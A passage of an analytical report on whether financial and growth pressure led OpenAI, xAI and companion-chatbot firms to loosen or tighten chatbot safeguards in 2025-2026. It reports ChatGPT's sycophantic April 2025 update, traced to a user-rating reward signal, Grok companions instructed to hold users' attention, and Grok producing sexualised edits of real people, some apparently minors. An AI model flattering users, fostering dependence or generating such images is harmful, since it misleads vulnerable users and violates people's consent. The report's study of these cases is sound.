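In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold video games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors and card networks, and removed some games. The much smaller itch.io hid all its adult games and books from search while it reviewed them, although the campaigners had not objected to many of them. Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that intermediaries had cited Mastercard's rules when they raised the issue.

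Such a funder can be wrong about what is harmful, and a company that fears losing all its payments may remove far more content than anyone asked it to. Its rules then become stricter, but some of the added restrictions protect nobody.

Business partners also have more power to demand stricter rules when the company can't easily replace the money they bring in. A card network is much harder to replace than a thousand advertisers. In July 2020 more than 1,000 advertisers boycotted Facebook over hate speech. Facebook made some concessions, but it had about nine million advertisers, the hundred largest brought in only a small share of its revenue, and its sales rose by 22% in the next quarter.

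Financial pressure can therefore lead a company to loosen or tighten its safeguards, depending on what the people who can withhold money want. They may want growth, a clean reputation or simply their interest payments. Musk could resist his advertisers because he was rich enough to bear the losses, which few founders of chatbot companies could do for long. For those companies, a change in who pays them, such as a move from business customers to individual subscribers, may be a useful early sign that safeguards will loosen or tighten, even in a year when revenue is rising.

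## Did OpenAI loosen ChatGPT when growth slowed?

In October 2025, as ChatGPT's growth slowed, OpenAI announced that it would relax some of the chatbot's safeguards, and leaked messages to staff give some reason to connect the two. But OpenAI's best-known lapse came six months earlier, when ChatGPT was gaining users quickly. And in March 2026, while still missing its targets, the company dropped the most controversial part of the October plan, sexual content for adults.

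OpenAI's own user numbers show that ChatGPT's growth slowed after October 2025. Weekly users rose from 500 million in April 2025 to 800 million in October, or roughly 8% a month. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* puts the figure at 900 million by March 2026, so growth since October had averaged between 2% and 3% a month.

| Date | Commercial position | Change to ChatGPT | Direction |
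|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fast growth in users | A flattering update, which OpenAI withdrew within days | Looser, then partly reversed |
| August 2025 | Fast growth in users | A new model that validates users less | Tighter, then partly reversed |
| October 2025 | Slower growth, and a goal of 5% more daily users | A plan for warmer personalities and adult content | Looser, if carried out |
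| December 2025 | Falling website visits | More weight on users' feedback | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Missed user and sales targets | Retirement of the older, more flattering model | Tighter |
| March 2026 | Missed sales targets, with a share sale in view | Cancellation of the adult content plan | Existing limits kept |
| August 2026 | Fast growth in revenue | A stricter version for teenagers | Tighter |
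| October and November 2026 | Flat revenue | No known loosening | None |

### The update that flattered its users

In early 2025 most ChatGPT users were talking to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI updated every few months. For the April update, engineers built many candidates and ran A/B tests on the best few, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Staff called the winning version HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

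Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users complained almost immediately, and one reported that ChatGPT had said a café selling soggy cereal had potential. Three days later OpenAI began withdrawing the update.

OpenAI traced the problem to a stage of training in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

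An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply about the cereal café scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering reply comes out ahead once users' ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight, although nobody has decided that the model should flatter people. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, prohibited sycophancy throughout.

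The company and the newspaper agree that good test results outweighed the doubts of expert testers, but they differ on how specific those doubts were. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some had only felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a much clearer warning than its public account implies. OpenAI also explained the launch by saying that users in the test had liked the model. It did not mention that they had come back more often, which connects the decision to a commercial goal.

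OpenAI's user numbers were rising fast in April, and in March it had announced a funding round of up to $40bn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries still describe the company as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and attract billions more from investors. But that pressure lasted throughout 2025, so it doesn't explain the timing of the lapse well.

Holmström and Milgrom's theory of staff incentives fits better. OpenAI had tracked how often people returned to ChatGPT since 2023, but it didn't require new versions to pass a test for sycophancy before launch, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. According to extracts from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on millions of daily choices between pairs of replies. The model was so popular that engineers kept relying on such signals,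 even though some staff warned that overusing them could make it unsafe. On this account, the danger came from success, as it did at some of the manufacturers that Mishina and colleagues studied.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to another possible cause: OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and cut the time it spent on safety testing. But many of those researchers worked on the risks of far more powerful future systems. And another month of testing might not have helped much, since none of the formal tests measured sycophancy.

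The withdrawal was only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG remained the default until August, so a researcher who recorded a four-day lapse would miss about four months of milder sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They do not tie every case to one version of the model.

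### The Raine family's allegation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and in October they added an allegation that the company had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm to increase engagement.

Adam's family alleges that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's safeguards twice, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened*. OpenAI allegedly instructed GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user brought up self-harm. In February 2025, it allegedly loosened the rules again, telling the model to "take care in risky situations" and try to prevent imminent harm, while still banning some other material outright, such as content that infringes copyright. The family says Adam's use of ChatGPT surged after the second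 change.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In a court filing that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These arguments address the cause of his death more than OpenAI's reasons for changing its rules.

Outsiders can check the wording of the rules against the versions OpenAI published, but not the motive behind it. An instruction to keep talking could serve to increase engagement, or to protect someone in crisis who might feel abandoned if the chatbot refused to continue. One teenager's rising use cannot show what the rule change did either, because someone who is becoming more distressed may turn to a chatbot more often under any rules.

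OpenAI released HH two weeks after Adam died, so that update played no part in his death, and GG could have affected only his last weeks. ChatGPT was also growing quickly in February 2025. If the family proved all its allegations, it would have shown that OpenAI loosened safeguards to grow faster, which is a serious charge but a different one from loosening them because growth had slowed.

### GPT-5 and "Code Orange"

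In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-safety group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

Many users called GPT-5 cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI let paying customers go back to GPT-4o, and Altman wrote in a post that the company would "watch usage" as it decided how long to keep older models (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI thus gave some customers a way around the new safeguards because they had complained, before there was much public sign of a slowdown.

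In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of the message from four employees who had access to it.

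This is the best evidence in OpenAI's record for the hypothesis, because the manager in charge of the product counted the safer model among its commercial problems. The four employees did not report that he told anyone to make it less safe, and staff could have pursued the 5% target with faster replies or a better search tool. OpenAI also tightened the safeguards before the pressure began, and doing so may have caused some of that pressure, much as Purdue's harder-to-crush pill reduced sales of OxyContin.

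A target for daily users is also risky because the heaviest users often fare worst. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But a team trying to get more people to return every day has a reason to keep these heavy users coming back, even though it should worry about them.

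### The promise of a more permissive ChatGPT

In the middle of October Altman announced that OpenAI would loosen several limits. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said OpenAI could now relax the restrictions in most cases because it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could choose a friendlier personality, and from December adults who had verified their age could have erotic conversations. That would lift a ban on adult content dating from 2021, when OpenAI stopped working with the companion app Replika.

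The Code Orange may not have come first, since the published accounts date Turley's message only to the month. Both parts of the plan were older than October. OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities that spring in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as part of its response to the April episode. In May 2024, it had written in the first Model Spec that it was exploring whether to allow sexual material in age-appropriate settings. Slower growth cannot have given OpenAI either idea, though it may have affected when the company acted on them.

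Altman gave adult freedom as the reason, writing in a post that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Others saw a commercial motive. Fortune (2025) connected the plan to fears that spending on AI would never produce sustainable revenue, and Axios noted reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. Zilan Qian, an Oxford researcher who studies dating chatbots, predicted that erotic content would bring OpenAI "quick money" (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). All three were outsiders inferring a motive without having seen OpenAI's reasoning.

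Altman's remarks are better evidence. In August the journalist Cleo Abram asked him for an example of a decision that was good for the world but bad for OpenAI's success. He said that the company could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal, and that it was sometimes tempted. His example was that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. When Abram suggested that such a feature would increase the time people spent on the product, he replied, "Apparently, it does," according to 404 Media. He also suggested that erotica would raise growth and revenue, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Erotic text chat is milder than an animated character, but Altman had described something so similar as a commercial temptation two months before the October plan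 that it is hard to believe money played no part in it.

Politics or competition may also have encouraged OpenAI to loosen ChatGPT, regardless of how fast the company was growing. The day before Altman mentioned erotica, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have kept children off chatbots likely to have sexual conversations with them. Elon Musk's rival chatbot, Grok, already offered paying subscribers a character that flirted.

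Some of the restrictions were probably needless for most people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But with 800 million weekly users, those shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Altman's claim to have mitigated the problem was also hard for outsiders to test.

### "Code red"

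On 1 December 2025 Altman went further and declared a "code red". Website visits to Google's chatbot, Gemini, had risen 14.3% from October to November. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that visits to ChatGPT fell almost 3% over the same period, from 6 billion to 5.84 billion. OpenAI also seemed to be losing business customers to Anthropic, although the figures came from one of Anthropic's investors and OpenAI disputed them.

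OpenAI planned to concentrate on ChatGPT and its underlying models for eight weeks. It postponed advertising, shopping features and some of its work on AI agents, even though it was counting on all of them for revenue. A company afraid of running out of cash would be unlikely to delay advertising to improve a product that most people use for free. OpenAI was under target pressure, and the target it cared about most was its position among users.

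Altman also wanted to make "better use of user signals", according to the Wall Street Journal's account of the memo. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann infers that OpenAI was prepared to make its models more sycophantic. The worry is reasonable, because users' ratings had contributed to the April lapse. However, a company can use ratings carefully, and by then OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy before each launch.

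OpenAI's actual releases point the other way. Fortune (2026) reports that users fond of GPT-4o complained that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had extra guardrails that watched for health concerns and discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. Work on GPT-5.2 had begun months before the code red, so the model is weak evidence of how the company responded. The retirement of GPT-4o, announced in January 2026 and carried out on 13 February, is stronger evidence. Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that it went on to miss several monthly sales targets in early 2026.

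So OpenAI removed its most flattering model while it was short of its targets, which counts against the hypothesis. But the removal put little business at risk, because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The pressure may also have been easing. According to The Decoder, Altman told staff in February that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. OpenAI also raised $110bn that month.

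### Why adult mode never arrived

OpenAI promised to release adult mode in December 2025, but moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. It postponed the launch again in early March and put it on hold indefinitely on 26 March.

The plan had met resistance inside the company from the start. Altman had announced it without warning staff, hours after OpenAI introduced a council of outside wellbeing experts. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the feature. Members argued that it could foster unhealthy dependence and that children would find a way to access it. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told them it intended to go ahead. Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* reports that a vice president who had also objected lost her job that month, which OpenAI says had nothing to do with her concerns.

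OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers retrained them on data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

The age check was a further obstacle. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software instead of asking everyone for identification, and at one point the software misclassified 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so about 12 million of them could have passed as adults. OpenAI could have caught more by treating every user whose age was in doubt as a minor, but then more adults would have had to prove their age. The company replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's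 *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. A scandal over sexual images made with Grok had alarmed them, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it had told investors that the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

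Meanwhile the company was turning towards business customers and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the same week it closed Sora, its video app, which used a lot of computing power and brought in little revenue. Gus Hurwitz, a law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he saw the end of adult mode mainly as "simply a pure business decision", and that this was a bad time to frighten potential investors.

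The reports do not rank these reasons. The technical problems can explain the delays. The advisers' objections do not seem to have been enough to stop the project, because OpenAI had heard them in January and still meant to proceed. Investors' reluctance and the coming share sale mattered more by March and may well have been decisive, but the project might have survived with a more reliable age check.

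OpenAI was missing targets both when it announced adult mode and when it dropped it. In October it wanted more people to use ChatGPT every day, and erotica might have helped. By March it was more interested in companies that would pay for coding tools and in future shareholders, to whom erotica was mainly a liability. Pressure to meet targets therefore seems to have pushed OpenAI first toward loosening and then away from it within six months, depending on whose money it was trying to attract. Because adult mode never launched, it would count as a case of loosening only if announcements were counted as well as changes to the product.

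### Advertising and the slowdown of late 2026

Altman once called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI still went ahead with advertising in 2026. When it announced a test in January, it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear for users the company believed were under 18.

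Late that year, advertising was earning an annualised $2bn even before the holiday shopping season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is about 4% of OpenAI's $50bn total. The advertising business was therefore well established before revenue stopped growing in the autumn, so the slowdown cannot explain why OpenAI started it. The slowdown may have made advertising more important, since Forlini reports that OpenAI answered questions about its flat revenue by saying that advertising was "scaling rapidly".

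An advertisement next to a reply does not loosen a behavioural safeguard, because the chatbot does nothing it was previously barred from doing. OpenAI would be loosening one if it let advertisers influence the replies or dropped the protection for minors. A subtler risk is that advertising rewards the company for keeping people in conversation. The reward is still small, at roughly $2 a year for each weekly user if OpenAI has about as many weekly users as it had in March. According to The Decoder, the company also considered in 2025 using ChatGPT's memory of personal details to choose advertisements. That would give it a reason to encourage users to confide in the chatbot. But advertisers might also restrain OpenAI, as they once restrained YouTube.

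OpenAI's most recent major change to ChatGPT's safeguards tightened them, and it came before growth slowed. Revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Landymore. In August, during that growth, the company began moving every user it believed to be under 18 into a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings.

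On 7 October, Common Sense Media reported that some of the new safeguards were not working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The report came about a week after revenue levelled off, so the failures are more likely to date from the launch than from a reaction to poor sales. Adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

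No loosening of ChatGPT in October or November 2026 is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI explained the April 2025 update within a week, but only because users had noticed the flattery and mocked it in public. Employees' accounts of HH's return rates and the internal objections did not appear in the press for another seven months.

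## Did xAI loosen Grok to gain users?

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, probably loosened its chatbot, Grok, at least partly to gain users. In 2025 it began training Grok on sexual material, released flirtatious characters with instructions to keep people talking, and let anyone on X alter photographs of real people. Former employees say that Musk was pushing hard at the time to make Grok more popular. Grok had about 89 million monthly users at the end of that year, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. But Grok had been provocative since its launch, and Musk's own tastes may explain the changes as much as his wish to catch up does.

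### Large losses and plenty of funding

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX bought it, along with X, in February 2026. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to publish xAI's finances in a filing that first appeared in May. The figures below come from the June version, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), except the 2024 revenue, which comes from *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). They cover SpaceX's "AI segment", which includes X and its advertising as well as Grok.

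| AI segment | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.6bn | $3.2bn | $0.8bn |
| Operating loss | $1.6bn | $6.4bn | $2.5bn |
| Capital spending | $5.6bn | $12.7bn | $7.7bn |

Excluding depreciation, share-based pay and one-off charges, the segment lost only $1.2bn in 2025. Adding capital spending brings the shortfall to about $14bn, more than four times the segment's revenue. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a matching figure for negative free cash flow.

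Musk's companies could cover the shortfall. SpaceX, xAI and X together raised a net $26.4bn from investors and lenders in 2025 and ended the year with $24.7bn in cash. The accounts combine the three companies, so they don't show how much xAI could have raised alone, but a business that can spend $14bn more than it earns in a year has ample access to funding. The group's finances tightened in early 2026, when its cash fell by $8.9bn in three months. But by then xAI had made the most important changes to Grok, and SpaceX expected its share sale to bring in about $74bn.

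Subscriptions to X and Grok accounted for $365m of the $581m rise in the segment's revenue in 2025, and advertising for $116m. This gave xAI a financial reason to put what users would pay for ahead of what advertisers would tolerate.

### Evidence from documents and former staff

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Some of its claims have much better support than others.

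| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| xAI asked staff to sign a waiver about working with sexual and violent material | A copy of the waiver, which two former employees confirmed receiving |
| xAI instructed its companion characters to hold users' attention | Source code from Grok's website, which the newspaper verified |
| Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds" | Two people |
| xAI dropped a rule that kept sexual material out of training | Three people on the old rule, two on the change |
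| The AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two people |
| X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers about sexual images | Two people |

The article does not make clear whether several of these claims come from the same two people. If they do, the claims support each other less than the table suggests. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Some later accounts make the evidence sound firmer than it is. For example, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) attributes the size of the safety team to internal documents, but the newspaper attributed it to two people.

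The waiver went to the team that oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's replies to help train the model. Staff received it in the spring of 2025, weeks before Musk left his post in the US government, and it included a warning that the work would expose them to disturbing content. On its own, the waiver is weak evidence that xAI loosened Grok, because a company also needs people to read sexual requests when it trains a model to refuse them.

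xAI's change to its training rules is stronger evidence. The company originally told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, according to the former employees, staff could label AI-generated nudes, and a team working on speech regularly trained Grok on explicit conversations. Outsiders learned of the change only months later. From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated, without measuring, that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

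After Musk returned to xAI full time, he promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. Like OpenAI's target for daily users, it gave staff a reason to keep the heaviest users. SpaceX's filing, by contrast, says that management focuses more on revenue and operating margin than on the number of monthly users. However, that statement dates from 2026 and doesn't cover the time users spend.

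The best evidence that xAI wanted to hold people's attention is the companions' instructions, which are explicit about it. Ani, an anime-style character released weeks after Musk's return, was instructed to be extremely jealous and to expect users' "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Instructions for another character recommended "a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. The code doesn't show who wrote these lines or what targets the writers had to meet, but the instruction to revive a stalled conversation must have been deliberate.

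### The image-editing release

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. From 29 December, users could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women or show them in bikinis.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that has long criticised Musk, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains the calculation. The centre used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, counted 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, and applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted.

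The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on far fewer images. If 23,000 out of 4.6 million images showed children, the sample would have contained about 100 of them. Even if the sample was random and every age was judged correctly, the true number could plausibly be between about 18,000 and 28,000. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives some independent support for the adult total. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.

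Both estimates cover only what Grok posted on X. SpaceX says its image generator produced about 10 billion images a month in the first quarter of 2026. The 4.6 million images equal a rate of about 12.5 million a month, or roughly one in every 800 images generated. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the rest were sexual, or how many showed real people.

xAI had been warned, if the former employees are right, and some of the warnings were public. In June 2025 an X post about Grok's willingness to undress women had drawn more than 27 million views. X's existing filters could not fill the gap, because they mostly found child abuse material by comparing each image with a database of known illegal ones, and a newly edited photograph matches nothing in the database. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and Grok's behaviour announced their departures in early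 December, shortly before the release.

### Partial restrictions, then lawsuits

The company limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav. X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes wherever such images were illegal. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such edits in the separate Grok app. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff.

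Charging for the feature probably reduced the number of images, because most users do not pay and payment details make abusers easier to trace. It also let xAI earn money from users who kept making them. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

Grok continued to produce sexualised images after the restrictions. In February, Reuters reported that Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when the user said that they had not consented. In April, NBC News found Grok publicly producing sexualised images of actors and pop stars, according to The Jerusalem Post. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described similar material in June.

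Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. California, Britain and the European Commission opened investigations, and Ireland's data protection regulator followed in February. In May French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into Musk and X, according to *French prosecutors reportedly escalate probe into criminal investigation of Elon Musk* (Davies, 2026). In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). The same month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

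On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). This allegation closely matches the hypothesis that pressure to gain users loosens safeguards, but the lawsuits don't independently confirm it, because both rely heavily on earlier news reports. Virginia does cite Grok's published standing instructions, which outsiders can check. These included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was under age. The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool.

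In early December the Commission's investigation was still open, and a European Union ban on AI tools that undress people had just taken effect.

### Did it pay?

Grok gained users quickly. Its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same days of December, according to estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower. Some of that increase could reflect people trying new apps over the holidays, but a rise in demand for all apps would not have moved Grok up Apple's chart of free apps, where it climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT into the top ten. Dodds's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn* reports that it was sixth in the United States in early February.

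These gains can't all be credited to weaker safeguards. Free photo editing is popular even when it isn't used to undress people, and the scandal gave Grok weeks of publicity. The 19 days also include days after the company began restricting the feature.

The increase lasted at least until the end of March. SpaceX reports that monthly users of Grok's features rose 31%, from 89 million in December to 117 million in March. Subscribers to Grok's own paid plans rose from 0.9 million to 1.9 million, although only the March figure includes a basic plan, SuperGrok Lite. The filing gives no figures after March, so it is unclear how many of the new users stayed.

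The extra revenue was small by xAI's standards. If each of the million new subscribers paid $30 a month, a high estimate given the price of the basic plan, they would bring in $360m a year, or about 6% of the segment's operating loss in 2025. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was only slightly above the quarterly average for 2025, though advertising is always weakest at that time of year. Renting out computers turned out to be far more lucrative. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month for computing power, more than three times what the new subscribers would pay in a year.

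*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports, however, that SpaceX had set aside $530m for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images. The reserve also covers other disputes, so it overstates what the images had cost by then, but SpaceX set it aside before Virginia and Oregon sued. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 212,000 such violations would add up to $530m.

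SpaceX also warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, including exploitative images made without consent, lawsuits and a backlash from advertisers. It added that new laws might force it to restrict such "less constrained modes", and listed this among the changes that could hurt the AI segment's results. Companies list even remote risks in these warnings, so this is only modest evidence that the modes earned much. But it does show that SpaceX knew the risks by then and still offered the modes.

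Most of the harm fell on people who were not xAI's customers, such as women whose photographs strangers had altered, so they could not respond by cancelling a subscription. Trout's argument that a safer product may sell better therefore has little force here. The harm is more like the pollution that Evans and Gilpatric had in mind.

### Rivals, taste or carelessness

The wish to catch up with rivals explains the companions and the new measure of usage well. Musk cared about Grok's rank in the app stores and had accused larger companies of colluding against it. During the January scandal he boasted that Grok was reaching first place in one country after another. But Grok had been behind ChatGPT since its launch in 2023, and for some of that time xAI kept sexual material out of Grok's training, so this constant pressure can't explain why the rule changed in 2025. The waiver went out several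 weeks before Musk left government, so his return to the office doesn't explain it either.

Musk's taste and opinions also explain much of Grok's looseness. xAI advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other chatbots refused. Musk makes sexual jokes about his own products. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with him and is fighting him for custody, said that he often told engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unafraid to offend. Some of Grok's worst behaviour had no obvious commercial purpose. In 2025 an update intended to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias" led Grok to produce antisemitic propaganda and call itself "MechaHitler", according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. As at Twitter, he seems to have wanted looser rules even where they cost him money. But his taste does not explain the instruction to revive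 a stalled conversation or the use of a measure that counts seconds.

Grok most likely produced the images of children because xAI was careless. The images had no commercial value to xAI. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. Two former employees said X's safety staff had struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Vergnolle found that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports to the European Union, and that in one of them it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

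xAI's segment spent $5.1bn on research and development in 2025. Hiring twenty more safety staff at $500,000 each would have raised that by 0.2%, so a lack of money can't excuse this. Carelessness isn't a sufficient explanation either. Managers released a more powerful version of the tool six months after the public complaints of June 2025, so they had, at the very least, decided that the risk was acceptable.

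French prosecutors have suggested a different motive. In March 2026, according to AFP, they told US authorities that the controversy might have been "deliberately generated" to inflate the value of X and xAI before the share sale planned for June. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Between Prosecution and Federal Juries* reports that they had examined posts in which Musk celebrated Grok's images while downloads were soaring. Investors could read about the growth in Grok's users in SpaceX's prospectus, but also about the investigations and lawsuits. xAI had also changed its training rules about a year before the planned sale, so the sale is a better explanation for Musk's enthusiasm in January than for the original loosening.

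The case therefore shows target pressure rather than funding stress, in the broad sense that xAI was afraid of staying behind its rivals. Even that label may fit only loosely, because no leaked plan shows that Grok had missed a numerical goal, whereas OpenAI's documents show that ChatGPT had.

OpenAI faced similar pressure and considered a similar product, an erotic mode, but dropped it after investors and advisers objected. xAI had fewer people to satisfy because Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, and would still hold about 82% of the votes in SpaceX after the share sale. Grok also had little government business to lose. A 2025 inventory of AI use by US government agencies named the supplier for more than 400 uses. Grok or xAI appeared in three of these and OpenAI in 234.

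## What did companion chatbot companies do as money ran short?

Companion chatbots act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Character.AI, one of the best-known companies selling them, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A year earlier, while losing millions of dollars a month, it had tightened its most important safeguard by ending open-ended conversations for users under 18. Its rival Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, then restored it for existing users the next month after they protested. Lawyers, regulators and customers seem to have influenced these decisions at least as much as the companies' finances did.

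### Character.AI's losses

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, set out its finances in a declaration on 13 October 2026. Adams also works for the company's financial adviser and had an interest in showing that a sale was necessary, but he gave the figures under oath. The table combines the figures reported in Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays reporting by 404 Media.

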